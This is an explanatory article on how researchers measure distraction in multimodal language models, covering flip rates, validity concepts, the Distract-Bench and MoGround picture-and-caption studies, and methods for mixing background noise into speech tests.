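# Testing multimodal language models for distraction: laboratory tests and naturalistic evaluation

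## What distraction tests and naturalistic evaluations measure

Suppose someone at home asks a voice assistant for a reminder to call the dentist at four, and the assistant sets it correctly. The next day the same person makes the same request in a café with a coffee grinder running. Somebody at the next table is telling a friend to come at two, and the assistant sets the reminder for two instead of four.

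That mistake in the café has several possible explanations. The grinder may have drowned out the word "four", or "four" may have been clear enough but the assistant took the time from the neighbours' conversation instead. The café may also have had nothing to do with it, if the assistant makes the same mistake at home on one try in twenty. A single failure can't show which explanation is right, so researchers run tests. Some tests add disturbances to a task under controlled conditions and measure how much worse the assistant performs. Others evaluate the assistant in conditions like those in which people use it.

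An assistant of this kind runs on a *multimodal language model*, a language model that takes in images, audio, video or screenshots as well as text. All of these inputs carry material that has nothing to do with the task, such as a poster behind the person in a photograph or an advertisement beside the form on a screen. A *distractor* is meaningful content in the input that is irrelevant to the task and leaves the right answer unchanged. A *corruption* is damage to the signal, such as blur or hiss, that makes the evidence harder to perceive. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because they lead to different failures. A corruption may prevent the model from perceiving the evidence, while a distractor may lead it to reason from something else even though it perceives the evidence clearly.

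In the café, the grinder's noise is a corruption and the neighbours' talk is a distractor, though loud talk is both. The two are easier to separate in pictures than in sound. A tester can write an irrelevant note in an empty corner of a chart without covering anything, but a voice that overlaps the request always masks some of it.

A *distraction test* is an experiment that adds distractors or other disturbances in a controlled way and compares the results with those from an undisturbed version, the *clean condition*. The same task, given to the same model with and without the disturbance, forms a *matched pair*. A *naturalistic evaluation* uses inputs, tasks and a setting that resemble actual use or come from it. Its disturbances are mixed and unplanned, and there is often no clean version for comparison.

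Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?*, list selective attention among the abilities that current benchmarks test too little. They argue that many failures in use come from attending to the wrong signal rather than missing the right one. This is a reason to run distraction tests, but they give no count of such failures, so it doesn't show how often distraction happens.

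### Three ways to count the loss

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 test items right in the clean condition. With the distractor, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong but 4 of the other 20 right, so its total falls to 72.

| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in clean condition | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong in clean condition | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

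Researchers summarise such a table with one of three numbers:

- accuracy drop = clean accuracy − disturbed accuracy = 80% − 72% = 8 percentage points
- relative robustness = disturbed accuracy ÷ clean accuracy = 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90
- flip rate = items that go from right to wrong ÷ items right in the clean condition = 12 ÷ 80 = 15%

The accuracy drop and relative robustness can be calculated from the two totals alone, but the flip rate requires the matched pairs because it depends on which items changed. Relative robustness equals 1, minus the flip rate, plus the repaired items as a share of the items answered correctly in the clean condition. Here that is 1 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90. If the distractor repaired no items, relative robustness would equal 1 minus the flip rate, so either could be calculated from the other.

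In practice, a distractor can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils, which hides most of the harm in overall accuracy. *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that answers questions about images, on 2,067 questions whose answers lay in the picture. The model got 941 right from the picture alone. Adding an irrelevant caption made 128 of those answers wrong and corrected 107 others. Accuracy therefore fell by only 1.0 point and relative robustness was about 0.98, even though the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, was 13.6%. Accuracy and relative robustness are enough to estimate the total number of errors, but they don't show whether irrelevant text changes answers.

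On multiple-choice tests, relative robustness can also make a weak model look robust. A model that guesses blindly among four options scores about 25% with or without the distractor, so its relative robustness is close to the ideal value of 1. Evaluations therefore need to report clean accuracy alongside the ratio. The same loss in accuracy also lowers the ratio more for a model with lower clean accuracy. A loss of 8 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.90 for a model that started at 80%, but 0.80 for one that started at 40%. The flip rate, by contrast, makes weak models look more distractible than they are, because some of their correct answers in the clean condition were lucky guesses, which almost any change to the input can undo.

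### Whether the disturbance caused the drop

*Internal validity* is the soundness of the claim that the disturbance, and nothing else, caused the drop in performance. *Validity Beyond Measurement*, an article on psychotherapy research, traces the idea to the psychologist Donald Campbell and to the question of whether a study's design supports the researcher's conclusion. Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. A model, however, can answer the same item with and without the disturbance, with no memory of the first attempt, so only the disturbance differs between the two attempts.

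Adding a distractor usually changes something else too. A caption makes the prompt longer, and editing an image may slightly change its colours or lettering. To test the effect of length, Zhou and colleagues replaced each caption with a meaningless sentence, repeated to match the caption's length. On average across seven models, the original captions flipped 7.8% of the answers that had been right, and the filler flipped 3.6%. So the caption's meaning matters, but without the filler test, the whole 7.8% would have been attributed to meaning.

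Chance is the other rival explanation. Many models generate text partly at random, so some answers will flip between runs even with no disturbance. Running the clean condition twice measures how often this happens. Having few items adds further uncertainty. In the worked example, 16 items changed, 12 for the worse and 4 for the better. A fair coin tossed 16 times would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. With only 80 items at risk, a measured flip rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 24%. An 8-point drop on 100 items is therefore a reason to test more items before drawing any conclusion.

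### Whether the drop is distraction

A test can show what caused a model's error without measuring distraction. For example, if a tester pastes a sticker over one of the hands in a photograph of a clock and the model misreads the time, the sticker caused the error by hiding evidence the model needed. The result doesn't show whether the model is easy to distract.

This is a failure of *construct validity*, which is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks by splitting each one into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. For a distraction test, the phenomenon is keeping to the relevant evidence, the task is a set of questions with irrelevant content added, and the metric might be the flip rate. Validity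 suffers if the task doesn't represent the phenomenon or the metric doesn't score the task properly. For example, the added content may actually bear on the answer or contradict it, in which case the model faces a conflict between sources.

Li and colleagues point out that benchmark items leak into training data, so a model may recall an answer it seems to reason out. Many distraction tests start from published benchmarks. A model that saw the original picture in training could do well on it from memory, then do worse on the edited version simply because that picture is less familiar. The drop would look like distraction but would partly measure how much recall had raised the original score. New items written for the test avoid this problem.

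Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 that introduced a benchmark. Nearly all had at least one weakness. About a fifth didn't define what they measured, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving out these estimates and tests can change a paper's conclusion when the results are splits like 12 against 4.

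### Whether the result carries over to use

*Ecological validity* is how well performance on a test predicts behaviour in real use. The psychologist Mark Schmuckler proposed in 2001 that researchers judge it on three dimensions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from programming interfaces with scores from consumer chatbots. It applies Schmuckler's dimensions to language models as content, task and context.

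Content is what goes into the model, which in the café means the voices, the grinder and the wording of the request. The task is what the model has to do, such as setting a reminder or choosing among four printed options. The context, or setting, is where and how the exchange takes place. For example, the phone may be lying on a table, the app may cut off the recording after a pause, and the person may be able to repeat the request. A test may be natural on one dimension and artificial on another. A recording from a real café has natural content, but if a quiz question follows it, the task is one that no customer would bring to an assistant.

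Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, call the popular notion of ecological validity ill-formed. They trace the dispute back to the end of the nineteenth century, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without pointing to anything concretely wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike on this. They argue that "the real world" is no particular place, and that researchers should name the exact situation to which a result is supposed to apply. For example, they would have researchers describe a study of where people look while baking a cake together as a study of attention during cake-baking.

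On this advice, a tester would say that an assistant "sets reminders correctly on a phone held at arm's length in a busy café", which somebody could check, instead of giving the empty description "robust in real-world conditions". The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined "ecological validity" for something narrower, had a method for checking such claims, which was to sample situations as carefully as experimenters sample people. A tester who cares about cafés would list cafés, hours and seats and record at a random selection of them, not just at one memorable café.

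Resembling real use is also different from predicting performance in it. Reading letters off a chart looks nothing like driving, yet licensing authorities rely on it. A lifelike test, meanwhile, may predict badly because it is short or its scoring is crude. Researchers can judge resemblance before running a test, but to check prediction they need results from both the test and the setting of use, which are much harder to get.

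Studies of existing benchmarks have found that they often differ from real use. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, De Vries and colleagues (2020) identified five common differences in benchmarks for systems that people operate through language: synthetic language, artificial tasks, no contact with prospective users, scripts or priming that steer what participants say, and single-turn exchanges. Bean and colleagues later measured how closely benchmark tasks resemble real ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain request. Partly real tasks, such as shopping on a mock website, appeared in 32.3%, and representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%. Tasks constructed for the test appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks.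 The categories overlap because many benchmarks mix several types of task.

On prediction, the main text of the same review reports that 31.2% of articles compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the counts in its appendix show that most of these, 119, were benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Only 23 articles, about one in twenty of those reviewed, compared their results with results from a setting closer to actual use.

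These figures also have limits. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed on how closely its task resembled real use only 32% of the time, the lowest raw agreement on any of the 30 questions. The review covers conferences only through 2024 and excludes benchmarks that need audio or video, so it does not cover voice assistants. The finding that comparisons with real use are scarce is probably more reliable, because it depends less on judgments about what is realistic.

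### From arithmetic problems to images

The current line of distraction tests began with a text-only test. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before it answers, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Shi and colleagues called the second figure divided by the first, here 0.76, "normalized accuracy", which is the same quantity as relative robustness.

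Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness two years later in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of how the quantities depend on one another, which let them place each distractor precisely. Irrelevant context affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved their performance, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

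*Evaluating the Impact of Environmental Semantic Distractions on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported that accuracy, coherence and consistency declined substantially as controlled distractions increased. It called for further tests in more naturalistic settings.

### Steps from edited inputs to daily use

"More naturalistic" can mean several things, and the café request shows how far apart they are.

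The *edited input* is the step furthest from real use. For example, a tester takes a request recorded in a quiet room and mixes café noise into the file. The tester can then set the exact signal-to-noise ratio, which is the level of the wanted sound relative to the background, in decibels. A lower ratio means a noisier recording. The tester can also compare each noisy recording with an otherwise identical one without the noise. But people raise their voices in noisy places, so even if the café noise is real, a voice recorded in a quiet room won't sound like someone speaking in a café.

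A *simulated interaction* has more than one turn, and software plays the user or the surroundings. The assistant can ask "Did you say four?" and the simulated customer can reply. An early mistake may spoil the rest of the conversation, or the assistant may recover from it, and a single-question test can't show either. The tester can still run the same scenario with and without noise, though the two conversations may diverge after the first reply. The test's realism depends heavily on how well the software imitates a real customer, who might give up after the second misunderstanding.

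In a *staged recording*, people follow a script in an actual café, so their voices suit the room, and the recording uses the product's own microphone. It can also contain *side talk*, speech that the assistant's microphone picks up but that nobody addresses to the assistant, like the neighbour's "come at two". The script still fixes what people ask for, and De Vries and colleagues list scripts among the ways benchmarks differ from real use. The same person can read each request again somewhere quiet to provide a close match, but no two readings are identical.

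A *live environment* is one that keeps changing whether or not a test is under way, such as a public website or a café during opening hours. The tester chooses the task but can't control many of the other conditions. If the assistant fails at noon and succeeds at three, the lunch crowd may be the reason, or the company may have updated its software in between.

*Daily use* is the last step. People bring their own requests, and nobody chooses the disturbances. There is usually no matched pair. A company could compare requests from noisy places with requests from quiet ones, but people ask for different things in cafés and in kitchens. Some will also have learned to wait until they get home, and the error rate for noisy places leaves out the requests they would have made there. Often nobody records the right answer either, so the only sign of a mistake is that someone repeats the request, corrects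 a reminder or misses an appointment.

The order is rough. It follows the setting more closely than the content or task, and a study can belong to two steps at once, for instance when a tester adds noise from a live recording to a scripted request. Later steps also don't always give better evidence. A developer who suspects that overheard times end up in reminders will learn more from an afternoon of tests with edited audio files than from a month of complaints, but will need data from customers' actual use to find out how often it happens to them.

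## Distract-Bench and MoGround: irrelevant content added to pictures and captions

Two sets of test questions from 2026 use the control that pictures allow. In June, Sun and colleagues released Distract-Bench, for which they added true but irrelevant notes to pictures. In September, Zhou and colleagues released MoGround, for which they left the pictures unchanged and added captions that didn't contain the answer. They also added irrelevant pictures to questions about texts.

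### How Distract-Bench adds a distractor

Sun and colleagues took 800 questions about pictures from three published benchmarks, two on mathematics and one on a wide range of subjects. Experts made the distractors for 100 of these questions by hand. Each distractor had to have an obvious meaning, be true, look plausible in the picture and be irrelevant to the answer. It could also lead towards a particular wrong answer, and the experts noted how it might do so.

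For each of the other pictures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then looked up three relevant expert examples and wrote an editing instruction, and the image generator GPT-Image2 drew the addition. Experts checked every edited picture and threw out any that broke the rules, which left 506 questions.

Each distractor is meant to produce a specific wrong answer, which the prompt requires GPT-5.5 to name. One example in the prompt is a puzzle about which group of cats fits a description of five kittens. The right answer is group D. The edit draws a red oval around group C with the accurate label "Five Cats", but those cats don't fit the rest of the description.

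One item in the finished test shows a chart of a night's sleep, and the question is how many complete sleep cycles it contains. The edit adds red arrows and the words "5 REM periods" (REM is the stage of sleep with rapid eye movements). Sun and colleagues print answers from eight models, six of which wrongly answered five, and several of them took the number from the label. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, followed the curve and counted four.

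This item also shows how hard it is to make a distractor both tempting and irrelevant. A sleep cycle normally includes one REM period, so the label is a reasonable clue, and some people would probably follow it too. Another item has a more clearly irrelevant distractor. The question is which of three waves has the highest amplitude, and the edit labels wave C as having the highest frequency, which is unrelated to amplitude. Four of the eight models chose C, although wave A is the tallest. Testing people on the edited pictures would show how much of the loss in accuracy is specific to models.

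### Reasoning models lose more to distractors

Sun and colleagues asked ten models each question twice, once with the original picture and once with the edited one. Six of the models are reasoning variants of open models, which their developers made by training a base model further to work through problems at length before answering. Five of the six started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so each can be compared with that base model.

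| Model | Clean accuracy | With distractor | Drop (points) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 | 0.92 |
| MMR1 (reasoning) | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 0.90 |
| MM-Eureka (reasoning) | 81.6% | 71.9% | 9.7 | 0.88 |
| R1-OneVision (reasoning) | 71.9% | 61.3% | 10.7 | 0.85 |
| Vision-R1 (reasoning) | 77.1% | 66.0% | 11.1 | 0.86 |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2% | 69.4% | 12.8 | 0.84 |
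| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (reasoning) | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 | 0.96 |

All ten models did worse on the edited pictures than on the originals, and every reasoning variant's score dropped more than its base model's. Three of the five Qwen2.5 variants beat the base model on the original pictures, but only MMR1 did on the edited ones. OpenVLThinker went from 2.2 points ahead of its base model to 4.3 points behind it.

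The reasoning variants' extra training barely changed how well the models coped with damaged pictures, although it made them worse at ignoring a clear label added as a distractor. Sun and colleagues applied 20 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, fog and compression, to eight benchmarks. When a base model and its reasoning variant had both answered an item correctly from the clean picture, in 91.1% of cases they either both stayed right or both went wrong after the corruption. The eight benchmarks contain different questions from Distract-Bench, so Sun and colleagues also corrupted the original versions of Distract-Bench's 506 pictures. On these, the reasoning variants were slightly more robust than their base models, by an average of 1.3 points of relative robustness. With distractors on the same pictures, they were less robust by 5.0 points.

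The direction of this result is more certain than its size. All six comparisons point the same way, but five share a base model, so an unusually good run by Qwen2.5-VL-7B would skew all five. The Qwen3 pair is independent, but its two losses differ by about 14 questions out of 506. The reasoning variants' flip rates averaged 5.9 points higher than those of their base models, but only 4.2 points higher without R1-OneVision. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less, as Qwen3-VL did compared with Qwen2.5-VL.

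### How distractors enter the reasoning

To test whether the distractors caused the wrong answers, Sun and colleagues counted how often the models' written answers mentioned them. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 9.1% of its right answers and 53.4% of its wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the figures were 32.2% and 67.7%. Wrong answers that mentioned the distractor made up 8.9% of all answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and between 9.9% and 15.2% of those from each of its five reasoning variants.

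These counts fit the explanation that reasoning models treat the distractor as evidence, but they don't prove it. A model that writes more is more likely to mention anything, including the distractor, and a model that makes more mistakes will have more mistakes that mention it. More than half of the wrong answers from each Qwen2.5 variant didn't mention the distractor. Some of the wrong answers were to questions that the model also got wrong with the clean picture.

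Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, tested the causal link more directly. They used an image editor to insert one to four extra objects into photographs of a single animal, vehicle or instrument, asked four reasoning models what the main object was, and listed the visual details each model mentioned in its reasoning. In one set of tests, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right more than 97% of the time when under 20% of those details described the distractors, and almost never right when over half did. Accuracy rose when the researchers blocked the model's access to its words about the distractors as it produced the answer, and fell when they blocked its words about the main object. The written reasoning therefore affected the answer and didn't just justify it afterwards.

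Bae and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Extra objects in the picture lowered accuracy without making the reasoning much longer, so the loss seems to come from what the model reasons about rather than how long it reasons. Irrelevant sentences in the written question did make the reasoning longer, and much of the loss in accuracy came with the extra length. This matches the text-only tests in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which reports that longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark in its comparison when the input contained distractors.

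Prompting an ordinary model to reason can also make it easier to distract. Zhou and colleagues told seven open models to think step by step before answering questions about pictures with irrelevant captions. The average flip rate rose from 7.6% to 12.0%. Some of this increase came from a general decline in performance, because the same instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary benchmarks by 1.5 points.

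Another test found that a reasoning model was no more easily distracted than the model it was built from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, added irrelevant images and written hints to school science questions. With an added hint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 7.0 points and MM-Eureka, one of its reasoning variants, lost 6.7. With a second image beside the original, both gained 6.6 points. An irrelevant image has no obvious way to help, so adding it probably changed something besides the amount of distraction, with the same effect on both models.

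The two results can both be right. Each distractor in Distract-Bench fits a particular step of a problem, so a model that writes out its steps has more chances to use it than to use a stray hint in a science quiz. This is only a guess, but it would explain why MM-Eureka lost more than its base model did in one test and not in the other.

### MoGround keeps questions with only one source of evidence

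When a tester adds a caption to a question about a picture, the change in accuracy may not measure distraction. If the caption gives away some of the answers, accuracy may hold steady even though the caption distracts the model on other questions. If the caption contradicts the picture, a fall in accuracy reflects the conflict between them rather than distraction. Similarly, when a tester adds a picture to a text question, the picture will have no effect if the text already makes the answer obvious, and the model will look robust.

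Zhou and colleagues built a filter to rule out the first of these problems. They started with real photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans, along with their captions. A commercial model, either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote multiple-choice questions about them. It then attempted each question three times: with the picture alone, with the caption alone and with both. They kept a picture question only if the model got it right from the picture alone and from both together, but wrong from the caption alone. For text questions, they applied the same test with the picture and caption swapped.

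In one surviving item, the picture is a painting and the question is what colour flag flies from the mast. The flag is pink. The caption describes scenes from Greek mythology in a ballroom and does not mention a flag, so nothing in it supports a different answer.

The filter rejected 74.5% of the 14,373 candidates, and 85.9% of those about charts. After removing duplicates, Zhou and colleagues had 3,418 questions. Two of them independently checked a sample of 250 and confirmed that the answer was in only one place for 97.6% and 96.8% of the questions. As another check, the seven models in the study answered questions using only the captions. They performed at chance level on the surviving picture questions, but 12.7% better than chance on the rejected candidates. Without the filter, many captions would have helped the models answer, which would have hidden some of the harm from irrelevant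 content.

### Weaker models change their answers more often

Zhou and colleagues then gave each model the picture questions with and without the caption. The flip rates ranged from 3.4% to 13.6%. The last column of the table shows each model's flip rate with the meaningless filler.

| Model | Right from the picture alone | Flip rate with caption | Flip rate with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
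| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71% | 9.1% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46% | 13.6% | 6.9% |

The worse a model was at answering from the picture alone, the more often the caption changed its right answers. Zhou and colleagues call accuracy from the relevant source alone "grounding strength". Across 70 combinations of model, type of material and direction of test, its correlation with the flip rate was −0.90, where −1 would be a perfect straight line sloping down. The line they fitted is roughly:

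flip rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy from the relevant source alone (both in per cent)

It predicts a flip rate of about 4% for a model that gets 90% right from the picture, and 14% for one that gets 50% right.

The correlation of −0.90 slightly overstates the relation. Of the 70 points, 28 come from very easy text questions, where accuracy was close to 100% and flips were close to zero, and a cluster like this at one end strengthens a correlation. For the picture questions alone, the correlation was −0.82, which is still strong.

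A more serious worry is that lucky guesses inflate the flip rates of weak models. There are four options, so if models guess whenever they don't know the answer, about two in five of LLaVA-1.5-7B's right answers are luck, compared with about one in twenty of InternVL3-8B's. Subtracting the filler's flip rate roughly corrects for these guesses. This leaves 6.7 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.2 for InternVL3-8B, with the other models between them in nearly the same order as before. Guessing therefore probably doesn't fully explain the relation, although a meaningful caption may also sway a guess more easily than filler does.

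Zhou and colleagues also made the pictures harder to read by shrinking them. Flip rates rose as accuracy fell, along almost the same line. Because the model stayed the same, differences between models, such as size or training, can't explain this result. It also suggests that corruption and distraction combine in practice, since a blurred photograph may leave a model more easily distracted by the accompanying text.

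The likely reason is that captions change answers that were already uncertain. For each question, Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the right option to the runner-up before they added the caption. When they compared an answer that later changed with one that didn't, the preference was weaker for the changed answer 87% of the time.

### Easy questions hid the effect of irrelevant images

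In the reverse test, which added an irrelevant picture to a text question, the flip rate was at most 0.5% for all seven models. Taken alone, this would support a common belief that text distracts these models from pictures but not the other way around.

Zhou and colleagues traced the result to their own questions. The model that wrote the questions had added a simple fact to each caption so that only the text contained the answer. For example, one caption says that a park is in Honolulu, and the question is which city the park is in. All seven models got at least 99% of such questions right from the text alone, and their answers were too stable for a picture to change.

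They therefore built a harder set from two published benchmarks, one of questions about photographs and one of reading-comprehension exam passages. On this set, accuracy from the text alone ranged from 66% to 96%, and adding irrelevant pictures made between 0.7% and 8.8% of the right answers wrong. Pictures distracted four of the seven models from text more than captions distracted them from pictures. Two models showed the opposite, and the seventh showed no clear difference.

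LLaVA-1.5-7B's results depended heavily on the choice of questions. In the first set, captions flipped 13.6% of its right answers and pictures flipped 0.5%. In the harder set, captions flipped 5.3% and pictures 8.8%. The text questions in the harder set were more difficult for the model than those in the first, but the picture questions were easier. A tester who used only one set would draw the wrong conclusion about which kind of input distracts this model more.

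Other studies also find that irrelevant images lower models' scores. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 13 models scored a median of 5.0 points lower with an unrelated image than with the text alone. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added unrelated pictures to questions about one picture. Averaged over three open models, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one extra picture and 13.3 with five. Plain black pictures of the same size lowered accuracy by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from what the pictures showed rather than from the longer input.

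Huynh and colleagues also checked whether the models had used the wrong picture. Adding five extra pictures lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 13.1 points, and telling it which picture mattered recovered only 2.3 of them. When they had the model choose the relevant picture and then removed the others, accuracy returned to normal if it had chosen correctly. The model could find the relevant picture, but the others still interfered with its answer.

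Liu and colleagues' results also depend on the material. On science questions, most of their models lost more points from added hints than from added images, and Liu and colleagues conclude that text is generally the worse distraction. But the images were neutral, such as landscapes and abstract art, while some of the hints were false, such as the claim that the Earth is flat. A false hint creates a conflict between sources, so it isn't a distractor. When they repeated the test on questions about everyday photographs, added images lowered scores more than added text for two of the three models whose results they describe. Qwen2-VL lost 5.1 points with added text and 10.2 with an added image.

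### Random sentences and the words around them

In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four open models yes-or-no questions about pictures and added a random sentence from Wikipedia, after screening out sentences that resembled the picture. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 10.6 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

The losses were often much larger when the sentence was introduced as a caption "possibly related to the image". On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 87.6% with no added text, 87.8% with the sentence alone and 60.1% with the introduction as well. Most of the new errors were false "no" answers.

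In a further series of tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the random sentence and its introduction together changed 16.5% of the answers when they came after the question, but only 3.7% when they came before it. The introduction alone changed 13.5%. Most of the effect in this series therefore came from the introduction and its position, not from the irrelevant sentence. The main results show a rate of only 2.3% for the same model, benchmark and wording, so comparisons within the series are safer than any single rate from it.

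Wang and colleagues also worked out which answers change. They define a margin *m* as the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no", so the model answers "yes" when *m* is above zero. Adding text changed the margin in a regular way:

margin with text ≈ *a* × margin without text + *b*

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the sentence and introduction after the question, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. Multiplying by *a* shrinks every preference by nearly half, and adding *b* shifts them all towards "no". An answer stays "yes" only if its original margin was above 1.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.9, which means that "yes" had to be at least six to seven times as likely as "no" before the text was added. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that captions mostly flip answers the model had little confidence in.

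The losses were smaller in a setting closer to real use. Some assistants search for background text before they answer, and the search can return irrelevant passages. In a test of this setup, such passages lowered the four models' scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

### Why these tests can't show how often distraction happens

The same seven models had very different flip rates depending on where the captions came from. The average was 7.6% on the test portion of MoGround's main set, which takes its captions from published collections. It was 2.6% on the harder set, for which Zhou and colleagues used a search program to find captions on similar topics. They also had a person write captions designed to distract the models for a small third set, where the average was 27.4%. One question in that set is about the only hat of its colour in a shop. The hat is red, and the caption lists white, blue, green,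 beige and black hats.

Two newer commercial models did better on the picture questions in the third set, with flip rates of 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. There were only 63 such questions, so those rates amount to about five and seven flipped answers. These flipped answers show that captions can still distract stronger models, but there are too few of them to rank the two.

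The models' error rate in ordinary use also depends on how often distracting content turns up, which these percentages don't measure. OpenVLThinker lost 12.8 points on Distract-Bench, where every edited picture has a distractor. The loss over all pictures would be about 0.13 points if one in a hundred had a comparable distractor, and 6.4 points if half did. Distract-Bench can't be used to choose between these figures, because its makers added the distractors themselves and designed many of them to cause a particular mistake. Sun and colleagues suggest collecting distractors from real pictures in future work. That could show how common distractors are, if the collectors sample pictures at random and also count those without distractors.

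## SCENEBench and other tests of background sound, mixed and natural

Distract-Bench required a new distractor for every picture. Background sound is easier to add, because a tester can mix one café recording into a thousand spoken requests. Tests of background sound therefore rely heavily on mixed clips. SCENEBench, published in March 2026, also included a small number of natural clips, and the models' scores on these were very different from their scores on the mixed ones.

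### How to make a noisy clip

The tester starts with a clean recording of speech and a separate recording of a background, and cuts or repeats the background until the two are equally long. The level of each recording is the square root of the average of its squared sample values. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two levels:

signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(speech level ÷ background level)

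To reach a target ratio, the tester multiplies the background by a factor *g* and adds it to the speech. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, derive the factor from the definition above:

*g* = (speech level ÷ background level) × 10^(−target ratio ÷ 20)

Suppose the speech level is 0.10, the café recording's level is 0.05, and the target is 10 decibels. Then *g* is 2 × 10^(−0.5), or about 0.63, which lowers the recording to about 0.032, a little under a third of the speech level. For a target of 0 decibels, *g* is 2 and the levels are equal. For −10 decibels, *g* is about 6.3 and the recording is about three times the speech level.

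The chosen ratio of speech to background sound largely determines the result. In *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?*, Yin and Choi (2025) mixed read sentences with household and street sounds and asked four models to transcribe the speech. They measured the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Kimi-Audio, the most robust model, had a rate of 1.7% without background sound, 4.2% at 0 decibels and 30.7% at −10. Yin and Choi found no public data on how loud backgrounds are in different real places, so they used the same range, from −10 to 10 decibels, for every scene. An average over that range therefore doesn't estimate the error rate in a real restaurant or metro station.

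### What mixing leaves out

In a real café, the walls reflect both the customer's voice and the noise, and the customer may turn away from the phone mid-sentence. Adding a clean voice to a café recording reproduces neither effect. Recording equipment can also cause problems. *SuperM2M* (2024) describes CHiME-4, a collection for which people read sentences from a tablet in cafeterias, on buses and in the street. Those recordings contain microphone failures, distortion from sounds too loud for the microphone, and uneven volume between microphones placed close together. The simulator in *The Voice on the Line* (2026) can imitate some of these effects, using 20,000 artificial rooms and filters for devices and phone connections.

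People also speak differently in noise, which is called the Lombard effect. Besides getting louder, they raise their pitch, lengthen their vowels and shift the vowels' energy towards the middle frequencies, according to *Voice Conversion for Lombard Speaking Style* (2025). These changes can matter even at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. In *Auditory-Feedback-Conditioned Flow TTS for Implicit Lombard Adaptation* (2026), synthetic speech modelled on an ordinary voice sample had a word error rate of 65.0% at −10 decibels, compared with 34.8% for speech modelled on a Lombard sample. Some of that gap is unrelated to noise, since the Lombard-based speech also had a lower error rate without noise (6.3% against 11.0%).

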